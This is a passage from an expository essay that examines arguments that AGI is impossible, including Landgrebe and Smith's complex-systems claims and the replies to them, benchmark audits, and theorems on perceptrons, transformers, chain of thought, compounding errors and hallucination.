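4. The task is *unrepresentable*, because no setting of the model's parameters would do it. This is true of older models that choose each word by looking only at a fixed number of preceding words, since they cannot add numbers of any length. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" liken them to these older models.
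5. The claim that a model could do the task is a *category error*, because producing human language is not a computation at all. Guerzhoy reads Chomsky's claim that ChatGPT is incapable of moral thinking in this way.

He also divides the first two kinds by whether the author says the limit exists or only that it may exist. The stronger claim needs a proof, while the weaker one is a conjecture, and critics often switch between them without saying so.

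Many of the arguments are claims about learnability, even when they seem to be about some other limit. For example, LeCun's claim that language models lack world models depends on whether a network can learn such a model from text. Finding no world model in a trained network shows only that this network did not learn one from its training data.

Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible. He also thinks sceptics are unlikely to prove it impossible soon, because they would first need a much more exact science of human thinking.

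### Does evolution cast doubt on P ≠ NP?

Arguments that human-level language is intractable or unlearnable usually depend on P ≠ NP or a similar assumption. Guerzhoy argues that making this assumption may beg the question, for anyone who thinks that people are entirely physical:

1. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language.
2. Suppose that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP.
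3. Then either P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.
4. Doubting P ≠ NP is unusual, but it is more reasonable than believing in so unlikely an event.

He allows that the unlikely event is not strictly impossible, because anybody discussing it would have to be on a planet where it had happened. The argument also assumes that a computer could efficiently simulate the physical processes involved.

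One can also avoid the conclusion by rejecting the supposition in the second step. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every case, but evolution had to solve only one. Finishing one giant sudoku doesn't show that all giant sudokus are easy, or give us any reason to think that P = NP. The existence of people therefore counts against the claim that producing language users is hard in the relevant sense, but not against P ≠ NP.

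Recent experience with AI also suggests that useful cases can be easy while the general problem stays hard. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, yet cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

Evolution did not succeed by trying every possibility. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. If each cell had tested a different string of bits, they could have covered all the strings of 132 bits, which is less than 17 characters of text. The human genome has about three billion letters. Natural selection kept small improvements and built on them, and the training of a neural network also proceeds by many small improvements. But evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet, so its success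 does not show whether a company could get the same result from the data and computers it can afford.

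## Is the brain beyond mathematical modelling, or must a computer be able to match it?

Van Rooij and colleagues granted that human thinking is a computation but argued that engineers could not find the right program in a reasonable time. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further, arguing that nobody can ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence, so even unlimited computing power would not lead to AGI. Other writers argue, also from general principles, that a computer must be able to do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical and a computer can simulate any physical system.

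### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith started with conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogues, and therefore no program that implements one. An AGI would have to hold a dialogue, so they concluded that there can be no AGI. Three years later, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), extended the argument to human intelligence as a whole:

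1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps this core argument. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so the argument does not depend on a soul or on any exception to the laws of physics. It is also not about the speed of computers.

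The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, such as combustion engines, which follow a closed set of rules. The weather, the stock market and every living organism are complex systems. Energy flows into them from outside, so they don't settle down. Small differences at the start can grow into large ones, and the parts interact differently in different surroundings. Even the list of variables can change. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) gives the example of a child who learns to swim, and whose behaviour can then vary in ways that an earlier list left out.

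They accept that people can partially model complex systems. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on a seminar with both men, they allow for models that are either general or accurate only for a limited time, like weather forecasts. They also expect AI to keep succeeding at narrow tasks.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three meanings of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. That example is partly out of date, because in December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its laser beams had put in, although the lasers used far more energy than the pellet released. Something is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. A problem is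 mathematically impossible to solve if no solution exists "for a priori reasons of mathematics", as with Turing's halting problem. When they call AGI impossible, they mean mathematically impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. They argue that any new mathematics that made AGI possible would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus. They are confident that their arguments will also apply to any kind of model people invent in the future.

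### A gamble that nearly everyone loses

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) centre their argument on one feature of complex systems, that they are not *ergodic*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. Suppose a thousand people each roll a fair die every day. The average across the group is about 3.5, and so is each person's average over the years. Now suppose they each roll only once and write down the same number every day afterwards. This second process is not ergodic, because the group's average is still about 3.5 but someone who rolled a 2 always averages 2.

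The exact definition starts with a rule *T* that moves a system from one state to the next and leaves the overall probabilities of the states unchanged. The system is ergodic if *T* never confines it to one part of its range. More precisely, every set of states that *T* neither leads into nor out of must have probability 0 or 1. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, for almost every starting state *x* and any quantity *f* that has an average,

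[*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] ÷ *n* → average of *f* over all states

as *n* grows.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodic behaviour with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the earlier amount. The long-run growth factor for a single player is therefore

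√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A few very lucky players account for the high average, and only about 14% of players are ahead at all.

This example does not seem to help Landgrebe and Smith. The gamble is not ergodic, yet every figure in the last paragraph came from an exact model of it. It also becomes ergodic if we record the factor by which a player's wealth changes in each round, instead of the wealth itself. This gives a long series of 1.5s and 0.6s in equal proportions, and a learning program could find the pattern by watching a single player.

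Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection. They reply that the simple example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because these lack regularity, meaning recurring patterns. But if the lack of recurring patterns is what prevents modelling, they need separate evidence that human intelligence has none that a machine could use. Human behaviour has some patterns. They mention breathing and sleep, and they accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax. Ergodicity does not determine whether the patterns that matter for intelligence are like these.

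Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity with machine learning through training data. Engineers train a system on examples from one distribution, *D*₀, and people then use it on cases from another, *D*₁. Low error in training guarantees low error in use only if the two distributions are the same. They argue that people and their surroundings keep producing cases that *D*₀ does not cover, so the guarantee never applies. This is a fair warning to anyone deploying such a system. But they conclude that the system will fail, when a system without a guarantee may still work.

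They predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", and cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, an experiment with puzzles, as evidence. Taken literally, the prediction is false. Nearly every long message a chat program receives is new to it, and GPT-3 answered most three-digit additions correctly although very few appeared in its training text.

Landgrebe and Smith made the same argument about self-driving cars in their 2021 paper. A car in dense San Francisco traffic might meet a low-flying flock of birds, a child chasing a ball or a confused pedestrian in fog, and they held that nobody could collect adequate training data for such situations. Waymo has carried paying passengers through San Francisco without a driver since 2023. Its cars keep to a defined area, and staff can advise them remotely, so they do not match human drivers everywhere.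 But they do count against the claim that a machine needs a representative sample of everything that could happen before it can cope with a busy street.

### Does an intelligent machine have to copy the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, rejects the second premise, that engineers would have to emulate the brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes *simulating* a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs by any method, from *emulating* it, which means also going through the same steps. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Researchers also don't need to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and an AGI only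 has to fall within the range.

Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI in their book and reject them. Rapaport thinks they can reject those routes only by treating "brain" and "intelligence" as the same thing. Whether intelligence needs a brain is one of the questions that AI research is supposed to answer.

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. They asked that self-driving cars have the reliability that mathematical proof can provide. But people drive without such proof, and Rapaport thinks a sensible standard would be fewer serious accidents than people have. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that conversation programs miss puns and give routine answers in emergencies, but people sometimes do the same.

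This criticism is partly unfair. Their definition of an adequate model, quoted in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), allows approximate models as long as the errors do not matter for the purpose. But this definition makes their conclusion harder to reach. They define AGI partly as the ability to handle the world about as well as people do, and people manage with very rough knowledge of it. To show that no approximate model could be good enough, they would have to set a limit on acceptable error and prove that every model exceeds it.

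The third premise, that emulation needs a predictive model, has a related weakness, because predicting a system is different from producing behaviour like it. Weather models cannot predict whether it will rain in Lugano on a given day next March, but they can produce a realistic March, with plausible storms and dry spells. Similarly, a conversing machine has to say something sensible, but it does not have to predict what some actual person would have said. Simon makes a similar distinction about brains. Even if it is impossible to copy the future of one particular brain, it may still be possible to build a system of the same general type.

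Simon also examines a short argument from the book for the fourth premise. The argument is that a computer and any process that runs on it are logic systems, so a program can model only logic systems. He replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A program can also behave in complex ways itself. In the Game of Life, a computer updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are simple, but often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it. Mathematicians have shown that patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so by Turing's theorem no procedure can predict in every case whether a pattern will die out.

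### A proof, or a list of failures?

The book's claim of mathematical impossibility needs a proof, and Rapaport could not find one. He separates two readings of the fourth premise:

- *Epistemic*: nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- *Logical*: there cannot be such a method.

Landgrebe and Smith assert that no possible mathematics could model the brain, but they mostly give evidence that no known mathematics can. They go through the known kinds of model and explain why each fails. Their wording often reflects this, as when they write that nobody can model the nervous system with any "existing" form of mathematics. Turing's proof about the halting problem, by contrast, also covers methods that nobody has thought of.

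To rule out future methods, Landgrebe and Smith appeal to leading scientists, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who in their account concluded that such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about calculus. He also doubts that the survey of existing methods is complete. For instance, the book states that computers can handle only three types of logic, but Rapaport names three more, one of which researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for some forty years.

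He also suspects that the fourth premise is true almost by definition. The book describes complex systems as ones that people cannot model well enough for reliable use in technology. If "complex" means that, nobody can dispute the premise, but it is no longer obvious that the brain is complex. Landgrebe and Smith could instead define complex systems by features such as energy flow and sensitivity to small differences. The brain clearly has those features, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that they make an adequate model impossible.

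The comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason. A well-tested law of physics rules out perpetual motion in every possible engine, including those nobody has designed, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law about models. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder could be long enough.

### The argument that brains exist

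Many people think that the existence of human beings refutes any claim that AGI is impossible. The simplest version of their argument is short:

1. Human brains have human-level intelligence.
2. Human brains are physical systems.
3. So a physical system can have human-level intelligence.

The argument is sound for anyone who accepts that people are entirely physical, as Landgrebe and Smith do. But it is not about computers, and it does not show that people could build any kind of intelligent system. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but engineers cannot work out how to build a power station from that fact alone.

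As Landgrebe and Smith report his argument, David Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do so, people can produce AI before long. He concludes that they will, unless something prevents it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that evolution produced intelligence but deny that this tells us what people can do. They argue that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive or reproduce the pressures that led to intelligence. They add that imitating evolution would be harder than imitating intelligence directly, so anyone who could imitate evolution would not need to.

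This is a good reply to a plan to rerun evolution in a computer. Chalmers's premise can also mean that if a process with no foresight produced intelligence, designers with foresight should be able to produce it by some other means. The reply does not refute that version of the premise, but evolution's success alone does not establish it.

### Can a computer simulate anything physical?

A more ambitious argument uses a principle David Deutsch proposed in 1985. The older Church–Turing thesis is that a program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Deutsch's version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Deutsch meant "finitely realizable" to include anything on which people can experiment.

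An ordinary computer does not meet this strict standard, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer to meet it. An ordinary computer can still simulate a quantum one to any desired accuracy, although it may need exponentially more time.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument about the brain in three steps, which lead to a conclusion about computers:

1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
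2. The laws of physics govern how its state changes.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.
4. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

In quantum mechanics, the state *ψ* of an isolated system at time *t* is

*ψ*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/*ħ*) *ψ*(0)

where *ψ*(0) is the state at the start, *ħ* is a constant of nature, and *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of all the parts and their interactions. A living brain is not isolated, so the calculation would also have to include its surroundings.

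Landgrebe and Smith first reply, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. It is a claim about the laws of nature, so nobody could prove it by reasoning alone. There is evidence for it, since no one has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot. But physics is incomplete, and Penrose expects a future theory to include processes that no computer can simulate. Anyone who uses the principle to show that AGI must be possible relies on an unproved bridging premise, much as Landgrebe and Smith rely on the premise that no adequate model can exist.

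Their second reply is that simulating a brain requires *H* and *ψ*(0), and the principle supplies neither. Somebody would have to specify the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their environment. No one can measure all that, and quantum mechanics rules out reading off the complete state of a single unknown system. This would be a strong objection if copying an individual brain particle by particle were the only way to AGI, but a network that learns from data gets its parameters without anyone measuring a brain. Supporters of networks also cite the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, though Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network.

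Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a person can't predict an open environment either. If the simulation did everything the person could do, it would have human-level intelligence even if it couldn't predict its environment.

Some people would object that a simulated brain doesn't think, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Rapaport answers that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate, particularly simulations of information processing. For example, a simulated calculator really does add. Searle raised the question of whether a simulated brain would understand what it was saying in his Chinese Room argument, but most definitions of AGI require only that a machine can do the tasks.

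In replying to Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith claim that people cannot obtain a model of a complex system, not that the system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They agree that simulation could still be possible in principle. They and the supporters of Deutsch's principle could therefore both be right, because a program that matches the brain might exist without anybody ever finding it. But this makes the impossibility a limit on what people can discover, which is much closer to infeasibility than to the halting problem, which no program can solve.

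### What benchmarks can establish

People who think AGI is coming often point to *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Landgrebe and Smith answer with recent audits of these tests. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix real faults in open-source Python projects, and each project's own tests check the result. The best systems reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 of the 2,294 problems.

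In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

Landgrebe and Smith quote the audit accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the scores were too high than they suggest. It covered the 138 problems that were hardest for models, and about 82 of these were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while leaked solutions raise it. The audit therefore shows that the scores are unreliable, but not how far or in which direction they are wrong overall.

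Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to resist leaks. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. They warn that the gap is partly due to the new problems being longer and harder. That December, OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Both scores come from the public part of the test, and OpenAI used its own setup, so the rise from 23% is not a clean measure of progress. But it shows how little one can conclude from a low score on a newly released test.

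Other tests have similar problems. When researchers hid a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question, some models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

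Their thesis is that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and a fault in one test cannot confirm a claim about every possible machine. They acknowledge that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence that it is impossible. A model that does badly on a sound test would not confirm their thesis either, because another model might do well.

Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless predict that machines would fail a test made up of new problems that developers had no chance to train on, and they expect such a test to support their case. Yet the same paper acknowledges that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests that resist leaks, including some that use only problems written after a model's training ended.

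## What do theorems about neural networks say about the systems in use?

Landgrebe and Smith looked for a limit on AI in the nature of the brain, and others have looked for one in neural networks. A network is a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it without building it. Several well-known proofs of this kind are correct, but each one covers a certain kind of network used in a certain way, and engineers can change both the network and how it is used.

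### One layer and two

A perceptron, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in the 1950s, along with a procedure for learning the weights from examples. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot compute some simple functions. The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

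Suppose that weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t* gave the right output in all four cases:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The second and third lines imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth line. No weights work, so no training procedure can find any.

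Adding a second layer lets perceptrons detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the first layer, one perceptron outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 if both are. A perceptron in the second layer subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds ½. The difference is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 if neither or both are.

The same method works for parity, meaning whether an odd number of *n* inputs are 1. The first layer has *n* perceptrons, and the *k*th outputs 1 if at least *k* inputs are 1. The next layer alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. If *c* inputs are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with *c* terms, which is 1 when *c* is odd and 0 when it is even.

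Minsky and Papert knew that networks with extra layers could compute exclusive-or. Their main theorems were about perceptrons whose inputs first pass through fixed detectors, each connected to only part of the input. They proved, for example, that such a machine cannot compute parity unless at least one detector is connected to every input. They had no theorem showing that networks with many trainable layers would fail. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning procedure, to carry over to such networks, and they called for research to test "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, could train a layered network to compute exclusive-or.

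Guerzhoy mentions a broader reading of the book, in which layered networks of the sizes then available could not tractably represent complex functions. That would have been a claim about the computing resources needed, and the proof about single layers does not support it.

### One pass through a transformer

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer first combines information across positions in the text by taking weighted averages, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so companies can train transformers quickly on many processors.

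Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this parallel design limits what a single pass can compute. Their theorem uses TC⁰, a class of problems defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, so it is a perceptron with equal weights. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with the same number of layers for inputs of any length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Parity, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰.

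The theorem is that everything a transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰, provided that its internal numbers have at most about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. This is because each layer's work fits into a shallow circuit and the number of layers is fixed. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), the limit holds even at precision far beyond practical use.

This probably excludes keeping track of five cups. Suppose somebody shuffles the cups *n* times and gives the model a list of which cup moved where each time. Applying the shuffles one after another takes *n* steps. For four cups, mathematicians know a shortcut that needs only a fixed number of layers. Nobody has found one for five, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that the task is widely believed to be outside TC⁰. This is unproved, but it would follow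 if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits of simple gates that may get deeper as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal list other tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations, that one pass cannot do in general if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem applies only to long enough inputs, so a transformer could still solve short cases of any of these problems. The theorem also covers only exact solutions. Real models have a maximum input length, and the theorem does not determine whether failures start below or above that length.

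Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that small changes in the assumptions can also matter. An earlier theorem that transformers cannot compute parity assumed "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. The models in use have soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a transformer with soft attention that computes parity.

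### Writing down the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem does not cover models that read their own earlier output, as chat models do. Many chat models also write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each new token requires another pass, which can use everything the model has written so far. For the five cups, the model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, so no pass has to apply more than one shuffle.

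How much a chain helps depends on how its length grows with the input. A fixed number of steps adds nothing beyond TC⁰, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains, because a shallow circuit can work through all possible chains at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10¹⁵ chains of three tokens, but this number does not increase as the input gets longer. The effect of longer chains is the subject of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, in which Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the following:

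- About log *n* steps add little. The model can solve only problems that need very little memory, and it probably still can't tell whether a network of one-way streets connects two places.
- About *n* steps are enough for the five cups, and for any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading the input once.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

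The second and third results rely on a slightly modified transformer, which can imitate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. So the limit on one pass does not apply to a model that writes enough steps, although a very long chain of steps may take too much computation to be practical.

A chain of thought of any given length has limits. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that if *r*(*n*) is at least *n*, then under mild technical conditions, for any *ε* > 0, there are problems that transformers can solve in about *r*(*n*)¹⁺*ᵋ* steps but not in about *r*(*n*). The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems with enough extra time. Transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other without slowing down too much, so enough extra steps must help transformers too. This argument alone shows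 only that transformers can solve more problems in *r*(*n*)⁹ steps than in *r*(*n*). To narrow the gap, the proof pads the inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps small relative to the length of the input.

Unlike the claim about five cups, this theorem needs no unproved assumption. But it does not identify a useful task that needs the longer chain, and it covers only steps that the transformer writes itself. A model that hands a long calculation to an ordinary program does not need to write out every step.

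In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what difference a chain makes. Small transformers had to track five objects through a list of shuffles. The objects could be in any of the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps, so a guess is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. Transformers that wrote the arrangement after each shuffle got every answer right, for lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced this chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained without a chain could follow only the beginning of a list. They tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. This fits the theorem, and also suggests that a deep network can track quite a long list without a chain before it reaches its limit.

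He and colleagues then gave the same task, described in words, to Qwen3 models, which are general language models that anyone can download. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right for four shuffles and 29% for eight when it wrote a chain. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3%. He and colleagues count this as confirmation, but a theorem about long inputs implies nothing about four shuffles. The models also did equally badly without a chain on easier kinds of rearrangement, for which shallow circuits exist, so the low scores reflect what the models had learned as well as what one pass can compute.

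### Do errors multiply?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models will fail at long answers because their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, then

probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For an answer of 1,000 tokens this gives

- 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% if *e* is 0.001
- 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% if *e* is 0.01

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of a mistake. Suppose instead that a model makes no mistakes on 90% of questions and gets one token in ten wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.01, yet about 90% of its long answers are correct.

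The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose that a model on course goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a model off course notices and corrects itself with probability *c*. In the long run, the chance that it is on course at any moment is

*c* ÷ (*c* + *e*)

With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, this is 91%, however long the answer is. Programmers rely on something similar when they run their code, read the error message and fix the fault.

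He and colleagues found that models do worse in mathematics with shorter answers, so extra tokens must do more than add chances to fail. On problems from a 2024 American competition, the largest Qwen3 model scored 82 percentage points lower when they replaced its chain of thought with filler. Their small transformers provide another check on the size of *e*, the error rate per step. The transformers got all the 128-shuffle lists right. With an error rate of 0.001 and no correction, they would have got only 88% right, so their error rate must have been much lower.

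The formula can also overestimate accuracy. The Qwen3 model scored 62% with four shuffles, so a constant error rate per step would give about 24% with twelve. It actually scored at most 7.5%, perhaps because longer lists made each step harder.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

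These figures do not refute the formula itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's earlier data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the chance of success declines exponentially with the length of the task, as LeCun said. But the rate of decline fell by a factor of 70 to 90 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and LeCun's argument sets no minimum for it. The measured rate also includes only mistakes that the system fails to correct. A system that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time makes about seven fatal mistakes per million tokens, but it may make many more that it corrects.

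### Must a language model make things up?

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no language model can avoid them. They imagine a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and a model that learns from examples of *f*. In their definition, the model hallucinates if it still gets some question wrong however many examples it has seen. Their proof is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about programs that stop:

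1. List the models, at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. List all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Let *f*(*sᵢ*) be some answer other than *hᵢ*(*sᵢ*), the answer that model *i* gives to question *i*.
4. Then every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

The proof assumes only that a computer could list the models and run them. It therefore covers every design, amount of training data and way of wording a question. It also covers a single model, since the list can consist of that model's training stages. Because the proof assumes nothing else, it also covers pocket calculators, encyclopedias on disc and, if their answers are computable, people.

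However, the proof defines the "correct" answers based on the models' own answers. If question 7 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 7 answers "Paris", then *f* gives some other answer, and "Paris" counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to actual models on the grounds that their formal world is "a part of the real world". But the theorem shows only that for each model there is some possible *f* that it gets wrong, not that the facts people ask about form such an *f*. Moreover, for any computable *f*, the program that computes *f* never gets it wrong.

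*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that every model will hallucinate on some queries, however large or well trained it is, but acknowledges that the argument assumes a true function outside the whole set of models. That assumption connects the theorem to the systems in use, and supporting it requires evidence about the questions people ask.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions. They let *f*(*sᵢ*) differ from the answers of all the models up to number *i*, so that model *k* gets question *k* and every later question wrong. These errors may still be too rare to matter in practice. If people ask question *i* with probability 1 ÷ 2ⁱ⁺¹, a model that is wrong from question 50 onwards makes a mistake less than once in 10¹⁵ questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts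 the theorem but argues that the errors can be negligibly rare.

Xu and colleagues are more informative when they name particular tasks. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* can't do it for large *n*. When *n* is 20, there are already more than a million strings. But a model can recognise that the list is too long to write out, or write a short program that prints it.

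They accept that a model could avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem does not apply when a model can consult a database or other tools. The diagonal argument depends on fixing the model before choosing *f* to contradict it, but the results from a tool that looks up *f* change with *f*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect false answers with how companies train and test their models. Their first result is about *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in how to answer. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and they prove that

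rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − small corrections

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date cannot tell it from the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues use Turing's method, which estimates how much of a subject a sample has missed from the share of items that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

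The bound assumes that the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that statements it gives a 30% probability are true about 30% of the time. The usual training objective pushes base models towards calibration, but later training can move them away from it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates, which uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

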